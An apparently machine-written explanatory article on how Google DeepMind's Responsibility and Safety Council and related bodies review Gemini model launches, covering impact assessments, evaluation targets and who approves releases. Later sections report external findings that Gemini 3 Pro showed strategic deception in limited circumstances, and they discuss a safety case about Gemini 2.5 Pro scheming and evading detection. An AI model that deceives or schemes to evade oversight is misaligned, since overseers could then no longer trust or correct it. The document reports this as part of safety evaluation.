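# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and the review of Gemini model launches

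## What the council is and which documents describe its work on Gemini

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is an internal review group at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's main artificial intelligence models. Gemini is the family of models behind Google's chatbot of the same name and many of its other products, and outside developers can also build on it. Before releasing a new Gemini model to the public, Google's staff test it, write an account of the benefits and harms it may bring, and put it through review. The council takes part in that work, but it is hard to tell from outside how large its role is, because nearly everything public about the council comes from Google, usually in a few sentences of a document mainly about something else.

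### Remit, standard and chairs

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, as it stood on 4 September 2026, describes the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) as a "longstanding internal review group" that evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. The council also advises research and product teams on the company's "highest impact work". Google's description has hardly changed since Gemini began. *Gemini*, the December 2023 technical report on the first models, describes an interdisciplinary group that evaluated projects, papers and collaborations. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides by the company's head of product policy and partnerships, lists research, projects and collaborations, as the web page does.

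None of these lists contains the word "models". The council apparently reviews a Gemini model as a project, and the 2023 report refers to what the council did "during the Gemini project". The council's remit is therefore much wider than model launches, and it could also review a research paper or a partnership with another institution.

The standard is Google's AI Principles, which the company first published in 2018. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Google updated them in 2025. The 2018 text listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and the 2025 text has no such list, so the standard for Gemini 3 differed a little from the one for Gemini 1.0. The principles are too general to test a model against directly. For Gemini 1.0, Google wrote "model policies" on child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment, and treated them as a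 sign of whether a model was ready to launch. The council gave feedback on those policies, as well as on the impact assessments, the tests and the measures to reduce harm.

According to the September 2026 page, the council's co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. It is uncertain whether both still hold that role, because DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in a reorganisation that same month. The page gives no founding date, other members or meeting frequency. The council was working on Gemini by December 2023, and the word "longstanding" suggests that it is older than that.

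Several other bodies at Google have similar names. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, works with the RSC on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The AGI Futures Council draws its members from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and makes recommendations on long-term questions. According to Google's February 2026 account, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases.

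### The Gemini models and their documents

Google has released Gemini in numbered generations, most of which include several models that differ in size and price. "Pro" models are more capable, while "Flash" models are faster and cheaper. The table lists the main versions. The card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page as of 23 November 2026. They show when the company published or last updated each card, which can be months after the model's release.

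| Version | First public release | Date on the model card | Other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Undated | Technical report, in at least two versions |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | Undated | Technical report |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024, as an experimental release | Flash-Lite: 10 April 2025; Flash: 15 April 2025 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | March 2025, as an experimental release | Pro: 27 June 2025; Flash and Flash-Lite: 26 September 2025 | Technical report |
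| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Pro: 18 November 2025; Flash: 17 December 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework report |
| Gemini 3.1 | Early 2026 | Pro: 19 February 2026; Flash-Lite: 3 March 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 2026 | 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026 | – |
| Gemini 4 | Late 2026 | Argon: 13 October 2026 | – |

Where the table has a dash, Google may or may not have published anything further. Google uses the label "experimental release" for early public access to a model before general availability. Gemini 2.0 Pro never got beyond that stage, and the page has a footnote about it but no card. The table also leaves out the specialised models for audio, images and computer use. Including those, the page has 28 Gemini entries, 16 of them dated 2026. Argon is the only Gemini 4 model among them.

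A technical report is a long paper on a family of models. The December 2023 report has 23 pages before its references, mostly about what the models can do, such as answering exam questions, captioning images and recognizing speech. The part on responsible deployment begins on page 19 and takes up about four pages. In it, Google wrote that it would share more detail in an upcoming report.

It later published a longer revision of the paper, which has much more on safety testing and covers the models that developers use separately from Gemini Advanced, a paid version of the chatbot. The December 2023 version has a short section on the RSC called "Responsible Governance". The revision has no such section, and the council appears instead in the passage on impact assessments. Anyone who cites "the Gemini 1.0 report" on the council therefore needs to say which version they mean.

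A model card is much shorter and normally covers a single model. Google DeepMind describes its cards as simple, structured overviews of how the company designed and evaluated a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 as a standard way to document machine-learning systems. Google keeps internal cards as well as public ones. For Gemini 1.0, staff wrote an internal card for each approved model after the reviews were complete, partly to keep a consistent record and partly to guide what the company would tell outsiders. Such a card can record the results that reviewers saw, but the format has no obvious place for what they argued about.

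The Frontier Safety Framework report is narrower, covering only the risks addressed by the framework. The framework, first published in 2024, is Google DeepMind's policy for severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds of capability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When Gemini 3 launched, Google published a report on how it had tested the model against these levels and why it judged the model safe to deploy. It is unusual for Google to publish its reasons for judging a model safe. Google describes its model cards as information about a model's creation, function and intended use, which doesn't include reasons for releasing it.

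### How Google tests and reviews a model

Google's safety tests differ in who runs them and in what happens to the results. A model's builders run development evaluations during training to improve the model. They change something, check the score, and keep going in whichever direction raises it, which Google calls "hill-climbing." The builders design these tests themselves or take them from academic benchmarks.

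The work on factual accuracy in Gemini Pro is one example. The team put fact-seeking questions to two versions of the model, and human annotators checked every answer. The version without special training for accuracy got 7.9% of its answers wrong, compared with 3.4% for the version that had completed the final stage of training. The team also asked questions that had no correct answer, often because they rested on a false premise, to test whether the model would say that it could not answer. The version without the accuracy training never did, while the other did about 69% of the time.

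An assurance evaluation is for governance and review. A group outside the development team runs it, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone, on data that the developers do not train on. The developers receive only high-level findings. Without this separation, they could train the model to handle the specific test questions without fixing the underlying fault, and reviewers would learn very little from the score.

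For Gemini 1.0, Google produced a set of hostile prompts in 12 languages and split it between development and assurance. Assurance evaluations also cover dangerous capabilities. In one test, Google gave the models access to a command line and set them "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The largest model solved various entry-level exercises, but all the models struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning.

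If the council sees test results, they are probably those from assurance evaluations. Google comes close to confirming this, since it gives "governance and review" as the purpose of these evaluations and describes the RSC under the heading of governance. The December 2023 report does not specify which results went to the council, or in how much detail.

The other distinction is between model-level review, which concerns the model itself, and product-level review, which concerns an app or service that contains it. For example, when Google tested the Gemini 1.0 models without the safety filters that a user would normally have, medical advice was one of the areas with the most room for improvement. Gemini Advanced had filters on top of the model, and Google told people in the privacy notice for its Gemini apps not to rely on the answers as medical advice. A reviewer of the model has to deal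 with the bad answers, while a reviewer of the product has to decide whether the filters and the notice are enough.

Different groups can therefore review the same model several times, so saying only that "Gemini" passed a safety review is ambiguous. Google's February 2026 progress report still describes one forum for model launches and a separate set of reviews for applications. The council's documented work on Gemini is at the model level.

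### How far the company's own account can be trusted

Google is describing a council that exists to check Google itself. Still, a company is unlikely to invent a committee and name two of its executives as the chairs, and its own staff would notice if it did. The council's existence, broad remit and leadership in September 2026 are therefore about as secure as facts of this kind get. It is much harder to know whether the council does its job well without a record of cases, such as a model it sent back or a risk it caught that the developers had missed.

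The published material contains little detail about the council's review. Google gave the council three sentences in its December 2023 report. One contains a specific claim, that the council set evaluation targets in policy areas such as child safety, but Google did not publish the targets there or say whether the models met them. Neither the section on responsible deployment nor the council's web page contains minutes, a record of a vote or a complete impact assessment. Such records may be public elsewhere, but without them readers have to trust that the review was done well.

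The agreement between the descriptions from 2023, 2024 and 2026 is weak evidence that they are accurate. They all come from the same company, and they would also agree if staff had copied a stock description from one document to the next.

For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. This outside testing provides evidence about whether the model is dangerous, but not about the council or how Google's reviewers reached their own view.

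Two omissions in these documents are hard to interpret. Google dropped the governance section, which contained the claim about evaluation targets, from the later revision of the Gemini 1.0 report. The council's role may have changed, or an editor may have been reorganising a long paper, and the two texts fit either explanation. The February 2026 progress report lists the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council in its passage on governance forums, but not the RSC. That would make equal sense if the council had lost its part in model launches or if it still did its work earlier in development, before a model reached the forum that approves its release.

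## What the impact assessments covered and who wrote them

An impact assessment is a written account of the benefits and harms that a model's capabilities may bring. Google's staff write it during development, so much of it is a forecast about people who have not yet used the model. Google's definition has varied slightly. The December 2023 version of *Gemini* refers to the benefits and harms of developing advanced models, while the revised version refers to those of the models' capabilities. *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), Google's paper on its wider process for AI, refers to those of "different potential uses of our models". Google probably meant the same kind of document each time.

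### How an assessment differs from a test, a rule and a threshold

Impact assessments are easy to confuse with evaluations, safety policies and checks against Critical Capability Levels. Biological weapons help show the differences because Google has addressed them in all four ways.

The 2023 impact assessments included "biorisk" among the harms to which the model might contribute. The safety policies in the revised report, which are rules about what the model may produce, cover guidance on how to make weapons. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) describe the safety policy as a set of rules that Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first models, had to follow.

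Evaluations provide measurements, and a Critical Capability Level assessment uses them to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. To evaluate biological risks, Google put 50 adversarial questions to the Gemini 1.0 models, and specialists judged how accurate the answers were and how much a non-expert could do with them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information about biological weapons, but that it had not reached the Critical Capability Level because its instructions were generally not complete enough to help attackers significantly.

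Unlike Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an impact assessment can cover benefits, lesser harms and effects that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as changes in employment. The assessment may be the only stage at which anyone at the company has to consider some of these.

### The December 2023 account

Google said that for its first Gemini assessments, staff used academic work on the risks of language models and the findings of similar exercises at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also talked to experts inside and outside the company and made "unstructured attempts to discover new model vulnerabilities", trying to make the model misbehave without following a fixed script. Only these attempts necessarily involved Gemini itself. Staff would have found much the same risks for any large language model of the time in the literature and the other companies' findings.

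The impact assessments focused on factuality, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biorisk, representation and inclusivity. Google did not report the findings for any of these areas. It said staff updated the assessments as the model developed and judged the possible consequences of each capability against the AI Principles.

*Gemini* reports that the impact assessments guided work on products and mitigations (measures to reduce harm) and informed deployment decisions. Google also based its model policies on the assessments, then designed tests for the policy areas and for "other key risk areas identified within impact assessments". For instance, it tested for cybersecurity and biorisk as dangerous capabilities, though neither is among the policy areas it listed in 2023. Weidinger and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, also report that impact assessments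 informed the focus of safety testing before Gemini's launch.

This gives the assessment more influence than a reader might expect from the few lines about it in the report. If the staff who wrote it overlooked a risk, Google might well have had no rule or test for that risk. A reviewer would have had to catch the omission early.

### Authors, reviewers and contents in the revision

The December 2023 report does not name an author for the assessments. The revised *Gemini* says that the Responsible Development and Innovation team at Google DeepMind conducted the model assessments and that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed them. The Google AI Principles team assessed products before launch.

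Having different people write and review the assessments is a sensible safeguard, since people are bad at spotting gaps in their own work, but it is limited here because both groups belonged to the laboratory building the model. Weidinger and colleagues describe the council as a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts. In the passage on impact assessments, Google did not explain what happened if the council found an assessment inadequate.

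The revision also gives more detail on what the assessments contained. The benefits listed are mostly time savings. A model that understands text, images and video can summarise long material, caption videos and write product descriptions. It can also describe pictures for people who cannot see them.

The risks Google considered are more varied, and include sexually explicit, violent and hateful outputs, harms to children, and "representation harms", such as stereotyped descriptions of a group of people. Google also analysed how people might misuse the models for surveillance, and considered the environmental and economic impact of multimodal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text. The December 2023 list does not include surveillance, the environment or the economy. The authors may have added them later, or may have covered them from the start without treating them as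 areas of focus.

### Harmful answers about images

The revision describes Google's work on one of these risks in detail, from the risk to the remedy. Gemini 1.0 could answer questions about a picture, and someone could use a disturbing picture to draw out a harmful answer. To test this, Google had experienced content moderators find images and write hostile questions about them. It chose not to generate the images by machine because they might have been less varied than the pictures users would upload. Staff divided the material between development and assurance evaluations, and human raters judged the answers.

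The models could produce captions that broke the safety policies. Google had been training them on examples of safe answers to harmful text requests, but those examples did not work when a request combined text with an image, so Google made new ones that included images. According to *Gemini*, the latest Pro and Ultra models then showed "notable improvements" on these tests.

Google was open about the failure, which makes its account more believable, but it gave no violation rates. After a notable improvement, one answer in ten could still have broken the policies, or one in a thousand. The account also doesn't mention the council, so it is unclear whether anyone reported the finding to the reviewers or revised the impact assessment because of it.

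Weidinger and colleagues give an example of how the RSC and the AGI Safety Council steer and request research. Reviews of early multimodal models showed that Google DeepMind needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias in answers about images and video, so researchers adopted existing tests and developed new ones. The paper does not specify which of the two councils carried out the reviews.

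The revised report includes some of the results. The models performed worse on pictures from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. When prompted, they also guessed at things a picture could not show, such as a person's level of education, although Google found no consistent pattern of more guesses about one group than another. This is a rare published case of an internal review changing what Google DeepMind staff did. It changed their tests, but the paper has no example of a review that changed a launch.

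### Surveillance

Google's concern about surveillance was mainly about the models' ability to turn images and video into text. Someone with thousands of hours of camera footage could ask a model to describe who appears in it and what they are doing, which would otherwise take a large staff. Under Google's method, a key risk in an impact assessment should lead to an evaluation, but the section on safety evaluations in the revised *Gemini* paper has none that measures this risk.

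The closest test is the one for unfounded guesses about people. Raters checked whether the model declined to answer and, if it did answer, whether it relied on what was visible in the picture. This tests for stereotyping, so a model could pass while accurately describing a stranger's clothes, companions and movements, which is the information a surveillance operator would want.

Google's internal testers also checked for privacy failures by trying to extract training data or hidden instructions from the model. The tests of dangerous capabilities covered hacking, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, the model's awareness of its own situation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers covered similar areas and also examined societal risks such as bias and factual errors.

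Google may have run a surveillance test and not published it. It may also have decided that terms of use were a better remedy than training. That would be reasonable, because the same description of a street scene can help a blind pedestrian or a secret police force. The revision links to Google's policy on prohibited uses but doesn't connect that policy to surveillance. Environmental and economic effects get even less space, as Google wrote that it had considered them but gave no findings.

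### Models, products and the February 2024 image suspension

In the revised report, Google gives Gemini API Ultra, the version of its largest model for outside developers, as its example of a model and Gemini Advanced as its example of a product. Gemini API Ultra also went through a product review, so the division was not strict in practice. As a result of that review, Google ran further safety tests on data typical of business customers, turned on safety filters by default, wrote guidance for developers and gave them a way to report bad outputs.

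To look for faults in Gemini Advanced, 164 Google employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Google also added a notice to the product that users should double-check its answers. Google wrote in *End-to-end responsibility* that its reviewers knew the risks might differ between a model and an application.

An incident in February 2024 shows how much the level of assessment can matter. That month, Google suspended the Gemini app's generation of images of people after the app produced historically inaccurate pictures. The revised *Gemini* describes impact assessments for the developer models that covered text-to-text, image-to-text and video-to-text uses, all of which produce text. As described, those assessments did not cover generated images, whichever model produced them.

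If anyone checked the feature, it was therefore more likely during the product assessment, which was the AI Principles team's responsibility. However, the responsible deployment sections in the two versions of the report contain nothing about how Google assessed image generation in the app, so they provide no basis for blaming the council for the failure or for clearing it.

### What remained in later reports and model cards

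By the time of Gemini 2.5, in 2025, Google said the council reviewed initial ethics and safety assessments of a model's novel capabilities and gave feedback during development. This is probably the same practice described differently, but the scope sounds narrower. Surveillance, for example, was already a risk with Gemini 1.0, so an assessment confined to new capabilities might not cover it again, even if the models had become much better at understanding video.

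Google disclosed less in the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind listed pre-release "Ethics & Safety Reviews" as a type of evaluation but did not specify who conducted them or what they covered. It did not mention an impact assessment or the council. The card has entries for benefits and risks, but the benefits are tasks that suit the model, such as advanced coding. The main risks are "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and possible deterioration over long conversations. These risks are faults in the model, whereas the 2024 account also covered effects on society.

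Google DeepMind's later model cards often link to an earlier card instead of giving an explanation. For the approach to safety evaluation, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* both refer to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The chain is longer for the Flash models. A reader who starts with *Gemini 3.8 Flash* has to go through *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) to reach *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). The cards for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash do not mention impact assessments.

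Links save space and make sense when one model is a small change from another. Google still publishes new safety scores with each of these two cards. But a reader can't tell whether staff wrote a new impact assessment for the model, updated an old one or decided none was needed.

Google has been clearer about this for severe risks. In July 2026, Google DeepMind said that 3.6 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas compared with 3.1 Pro, and was therefore unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level. The company did extra tests on cyberattacks and relied on the older model's results for the rest. A month later, it reported a new assessment of 3.7 Flash. Unlike 3.1 Pro, this model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The alert threshold is an early warning set below the capability level. Google had revised the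 framework between the two reports, so the results may not be strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a small step in the version number does not guarantee a small change in risk, and the same could be true of the harms in an impact assessment.

Google still uses the term "impact assessment" in its work on robotics. In the July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that its previous impact assessment and risk analysis work, as discussed for Gemini Robotics 1.5, remained relevant. So the company sometimes carries an old assessment over to a new model. It may do the same for the main Gemini models, but the robotics card is not evidence that it does.

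### Whether Google has published a full assessment

Google appears never to have published a complete impact assessment for a Gemini model. The closest thing is the passage on benefits and risks in the revised *Gemini*, which is about two paragraphs long and has no estimate of how likely or serious each harm would be. Without those estimates, outsiders can check whether a risk was listed but not whether Google gave it the right weight.

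Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* goes further, but on a narrower subject. Staff looked for scenarios in which the model could plausibly help an attacker cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement, and acknowledged that their harm estimates were highly uncertain. This resembles the work behind an impact assessment, but it covers only severe harm and leaves out the benefits.

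There may be good reasons for keeping the full assessments private. A detailed account of how to misuse a model could help people do so, and staff may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their work. Neither reason applies strongly to the analysis of electricity use or the effect on jobs, which Google could publish without making the models easier to misuse.

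## What the council decided and what it only advised on

Google has described the council's authority in several ways since 2023, and the descriptions mix four powers. The first is giving feedback, which the people building the model can ignore. The second is setting standards, which means deciding how well a model has to do on a test, even if other people run the test. The third is informing a decision that someone else makes. The fourth is approving or refusing a release, and only this power would let the council stop a model.

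The table groups Google's statements about the council by the kind of power they describe. It includes a statement about Imagen 3, a Google DeepMind image generator, and one from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which applies to the company's most capable models in general.

| Date | Subject | Operative words | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | "input and feedback" | Giving feedback |
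| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | "set specific evaluation targets" | Setting a standard |
| Later revision | Gemini 1.0 | impact assessments "reviewed by" the council | Giving feedback, perhaps more |
| August 2024 | Imagen 3 | "to make release decisions" | Approving or refusing a release |
| February 2025 | Severe risks | "reviewed and approved" | Approving a response plan |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | "feedback and guidance" | Giving feedback |
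| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | "informs release decisions" | Informing a decision |

### The evaluation targets for Gemini 1.0

The most specific act in the table concerns the evaluation targets. Google did not explain what a target was. It may have been a score, such as the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers, or a subject that the tests had to cover. A score seems more likely, because Google's model policies already listed the subjects.

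If the targets were scores, the council had real influence over the launch. Google treated the model policies as a sign of whether a model was ready, so a target in one of those areas would have been close to a condition for release. But the December 2023 version of *Gemini* does not explain what happened when a model missed a target. If executives could launch it anyway, the target was only advice. The council would also have had less influence if it chose the number after the results came in, since it could have picked a score the model had already achieved.

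The same version refers to internal cards for each "approved" Gemini model but doesn't name who approved the models. The council is the only governance body named in that part of the paper, which suggests that it had a say in the approval. Google may equally have left the approver out because the final decision was an ordinary management one.

Google left the targets out of the revised *Gemini*, but it added that outside testers' results also go to "governance groups". In 2023, it had written only that the testers reported their results to "the Google DeepMind team". If the council was one of the governance groups, it no longer had to rely entirely on the laboratory's own staff for information about the model.

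### Child safety after 2023

Child safety is the only area Google named when describing the targets, so it is the best one to follow through later models. According to the revised *Gemini*, specialists in Google's Trust and Safety department, which is outside DeepMind, wrote hostile prompts about child safety and judged the answers. In 2025, Google reported that the Gemini 2.5 models met or improved on "launch thresholds" for child safety, and it credited those thresholds to "expert teams". The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, from February 2026, also credits "expert teams".

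The council may have lost the power to set this standard. But the accounts are also compatible if specialists propose a number and the council adopts it. That would be sensible, because a panel of senior staff with responsibilities across the whole laboratory is unlikely to know how many failures on a child safety test are tolerable, or which failures are serious.

Who sets the threshold matters in practice. If it allows ten failures in a test and the model has eight, a reviewer has little left to decide unless they are willing to argue that the threshold was wrong. Google said it reported the assurance results for Gemini 2.5 to the council as part of its release review, so the council probably learned whether the models had met the child safety thresholds, whoever set them. Google told the public that the models had met the thresholds but published neither the thresholds nor the scores,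 so outsiders can't tell whether the models passed easily or narrowly.

### Making release decisions and informing them

Google's account of Imagen 3 describes the council as having the most power over a release. Before a launch, the council reviewed a model's performance, using assessments and tests from the whole project, "to make release decisions". This most naturally means that the council itself decided whether to release a model.

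Some of the evidence the council would have had is public. In one assurance evaluation, testers asked Imagen 3 for 100 pictures of people in each of 140 professions and sorted the results by apparent skin tone, gender and age. The lightest group of skin tones made up 59% of the pictures, down from 71% for Imagen 2, the previous model. The darkest group made up 0.3%, up from none. Google released Imagen 3, so whoever approved it accepted a model that was less skewed than Imagen 2 but still heavily skewed. Google published these figures but not the reasoning behind the decision.

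A year later, Google wrote that the council "informs release decisions" for Gemini 2.5, which implies that somebody else makes them. The change in wording is weak evidence that the council had lost power in between, or that it never had the final say over Gemini, which matters far more to Google's business than an image generator. In both accounts the council looks at test results shortly before a release, and two employees could have used these different verbs to describe the same meeting.

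Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published between the two, describes "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI, who assess test results, mitigations and risks before "making a launch decision". Two executives chair the council, so its members could be these reviewers. But the passage covers applications as well as models, and some parts of Google, including its cloud business, had their own review processes. The report is better evidence that senior people made launch decisions than that the council did.

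Reviewers also had options between approving and refusing a release. In tests, the Gemini 2.5 models were more likely to make unfounded guesses about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. Questions about images led to more policy violations than other kinds of input, though Google described the overall rates as low. Google gave the findings to the teams putting the models into products, who could add protections such as safety filters. The council could therefore have supported the release while asking for more protections in the products, but Google did not disclose what the council recommended.

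### The Launch Review forum

In its February 2026 progress report, Google wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". This is the clearest public statement of who decides. The forum could be the council under a new name, its replacement, or a separate body that works alongside it.

A new name would explain why both bodies belong to Google DeepMind and review models before release. However, Google DeepMind's website still used the council's name in September 2026, seven months after the progress report. According to that page, the council also reviews research and collaborations, which would be odd work for a forum that reviews launches. Google might have renamed only the council's meetings on launches, but there is no direct evidence of this.

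The 2026 passage does not mention the council, which is consistent with the council having been replaced. So is the website, which describes the council as evaluating and advising but not as approving releases. The website is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google's general description of the council also omitted release decisions in the years when the council took part in them.

The most likely explanation is that the two bodies work together, with the council reviewing a model's risks during development and giving its view of the test results, and the forum then deciding. If the council informed release decisions in 2025, someone else presumably made them, and the forum is an obvious candidate. On this reading, the only necessary change in 2026 was that Google named a decision-maker it had previously left anonymous. The Imagen 3 statement fits this explanation less well, and Google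 has not disclosed when it set up the forum or who sits on it. If the council's chairs are also members of the forum, the division between advice and approval may not mean much in practice.

Google wrote that the AGI Futures Council complements the launch forums. The council's subjects include technical safety priorities, international standards and support for ambitious scientific projects. Google did not give it a role in approving individual models.

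### Who decides when a model nears a Critical Capability Level

Google has a separate procedure for severe risks. Under version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, staff regularly test the most powerful models for signs that they are approaching a Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. The plan may call for more tests, stronger safeguards, or a pause in deployment or further development.

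Google DeepMind wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve these plans, and gave the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples. The RSC could therefore approve a plan that stopped a release. But the company could follow the rule without involving the RSC, by sending the plan to one of the other two councils. The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for periodically reviewing how the company carried out the framework.

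The labels on these bodies do not reliably show their powers. In February 2025, the framework listed the AGI Safety Council among the bodies that could approve a response plan. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the council makes recommendations on safety measures, which sounds purely advisory. The RSC, too, may advise in one procedure and decide in another.

The rule soon applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in 2025 reached the alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks, though not the Critical Capability Level. Google responded with a plan to test its models' hacking abilities more often and speed up work on safeguards. One of the governance bodies should have approved that plan, but Google did not name the body.

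If a model had reached a misuse level, version 2.0 also required staff to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. A governance body then had to find the safety case adequate before Google could make the model generally available.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3* gave this decision to an "appropriate governance function" and no longer named the body responsible. It also widened the rule, requiring the function to approve any external deployment of such a model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the function also had to approve large-scale use inside the company.

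Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published in April 2026, has a short section on governance that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. It doesn't name the RSC or any other body. The body responsible has to decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. That body may also allow a low-risk deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, without the usual capability assessment.

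These decisions leave a lot of room for judgement. When assessing the remaining risk, for example, staff may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add less danger. Careful reviewers could disagree about how much weight to give this. Google may have removed the committees' names from the framework simply to avoid revising it after each reorganisation, but it is now harder to hold anyone responsible for these decisions.

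### The approval of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the technical judgement and the launch decision can differ. In the cyberattack evaluations, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that tested individual skills, but it could not complete any of 13 newer challenges that simulated a whole attack. After cybersecurity experts reviewed the results, Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

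External testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's specialists accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection or understanding its own situation.

Those were judgements about what the model could do. Google wrote only that the launch decision was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes". The council and the Launch Review forum may each have been part of those processes.

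In the same document, Google was much more open about the approval of a 610-person study that tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. It named the ethics committee that approved the study and explained that academics from outside the company staff and chair the committee. Google did not name the body that approved the launch, which affected far more people, or explain how independent that body was.

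### Whether a safety case informed the Gemini 2.5 release

Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case about Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

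For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They also studied the Frontier Safety Framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but still could not tell whether Google had used the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as exploratory research. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

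The framework makes the research explanation somewhat more likely. Version 2.0 required a safety case before general release only if a model had reached a misuse level, and Google had concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no Critical Capability Level. Also, the argument was about using the model inside Google, so it could have been only part of the case for releasing it publicly.

If reviewers at Google did rely on the safety case, they relied on the disputed premise that causing serious damage requires exceptional stealth. The external team pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That damage required only access to an important system and a failure of the normal checks. A council member would have had good reason to raise this objection, but no public record shows whether the council saw the safety case.

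### The September 2026 reorganisation

DIGITIMES reported that DeepMind's responsibility team would move to Google's global affairs division in the September 2026 reorganisation. The effect on the council is uncertain. The council is a review group whose members can come from different departments, so it could continue after the move. But one of its chairs was DeepMind's vice president for responsibility, and the team that wrote the Gemini 1.0 impact assessments did work that a responsibility team would normally do.

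The move could make review more independent. If the people who write the assessments now work outside the laboratory, they no longer answer to the managers who want to launch the model. But they may hear about a new capability later than before, and have less influence over the engineers who could change it. A global affairs division usually deals with governments and public policy, which could give its staff reasons to care about how a risk looks as well as how serious it is.

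How the reorganisation affects Gemini depends mostly on who can still stop a launch. If the Launch Review forum has that power and stays in DeepMind, the reorganisation may have changed only who advises on launches.

### Refusals, conditions and delays

Google does not appear to have publicly said that the council refused, delayed or attached conditions to a Gemini release. The 2023 evaluation targets come closest, since they would have been conditions if the release depended on meeting them. A review before launch led to extra safety filters for Gemini API Ultra, but Google attributed them to the product review, not the council.

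The lack of known refusals is weak evidence that the council has no power. Companies seldom announce that they nearly released something unsafe, and a team that knows its targets in advance will usually try to fix a model before the final review. But the public record would look the same if the council had approved everything it reviewed.

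## When review happened in relation to release and publication

The council could affect a launch only if it finished its review before people outside Google could use the model. Checking this requires knowing when the internal review ended, when the public first got access, and when Google published an account of its safety testing. The access and publication dates are usually easy to find, but Google does not appear to have published the date the internal review ended for any Gemini model.

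A long gap between access and publication doesn't prove that the testing was late. Staff could finish the tests, get approval to launch, and then spend several weeks writing up the results and removing anything that would help an attacker. However, publishing on release day would show that Google had the results by then. When it publishes them three weeks later, outsiders have only the company's word that it didn't produce some of them after the release.

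| Model | First public access | First model card or report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | December 2023 | Less than a month |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | No card listed on 23 November | At least 13 days |
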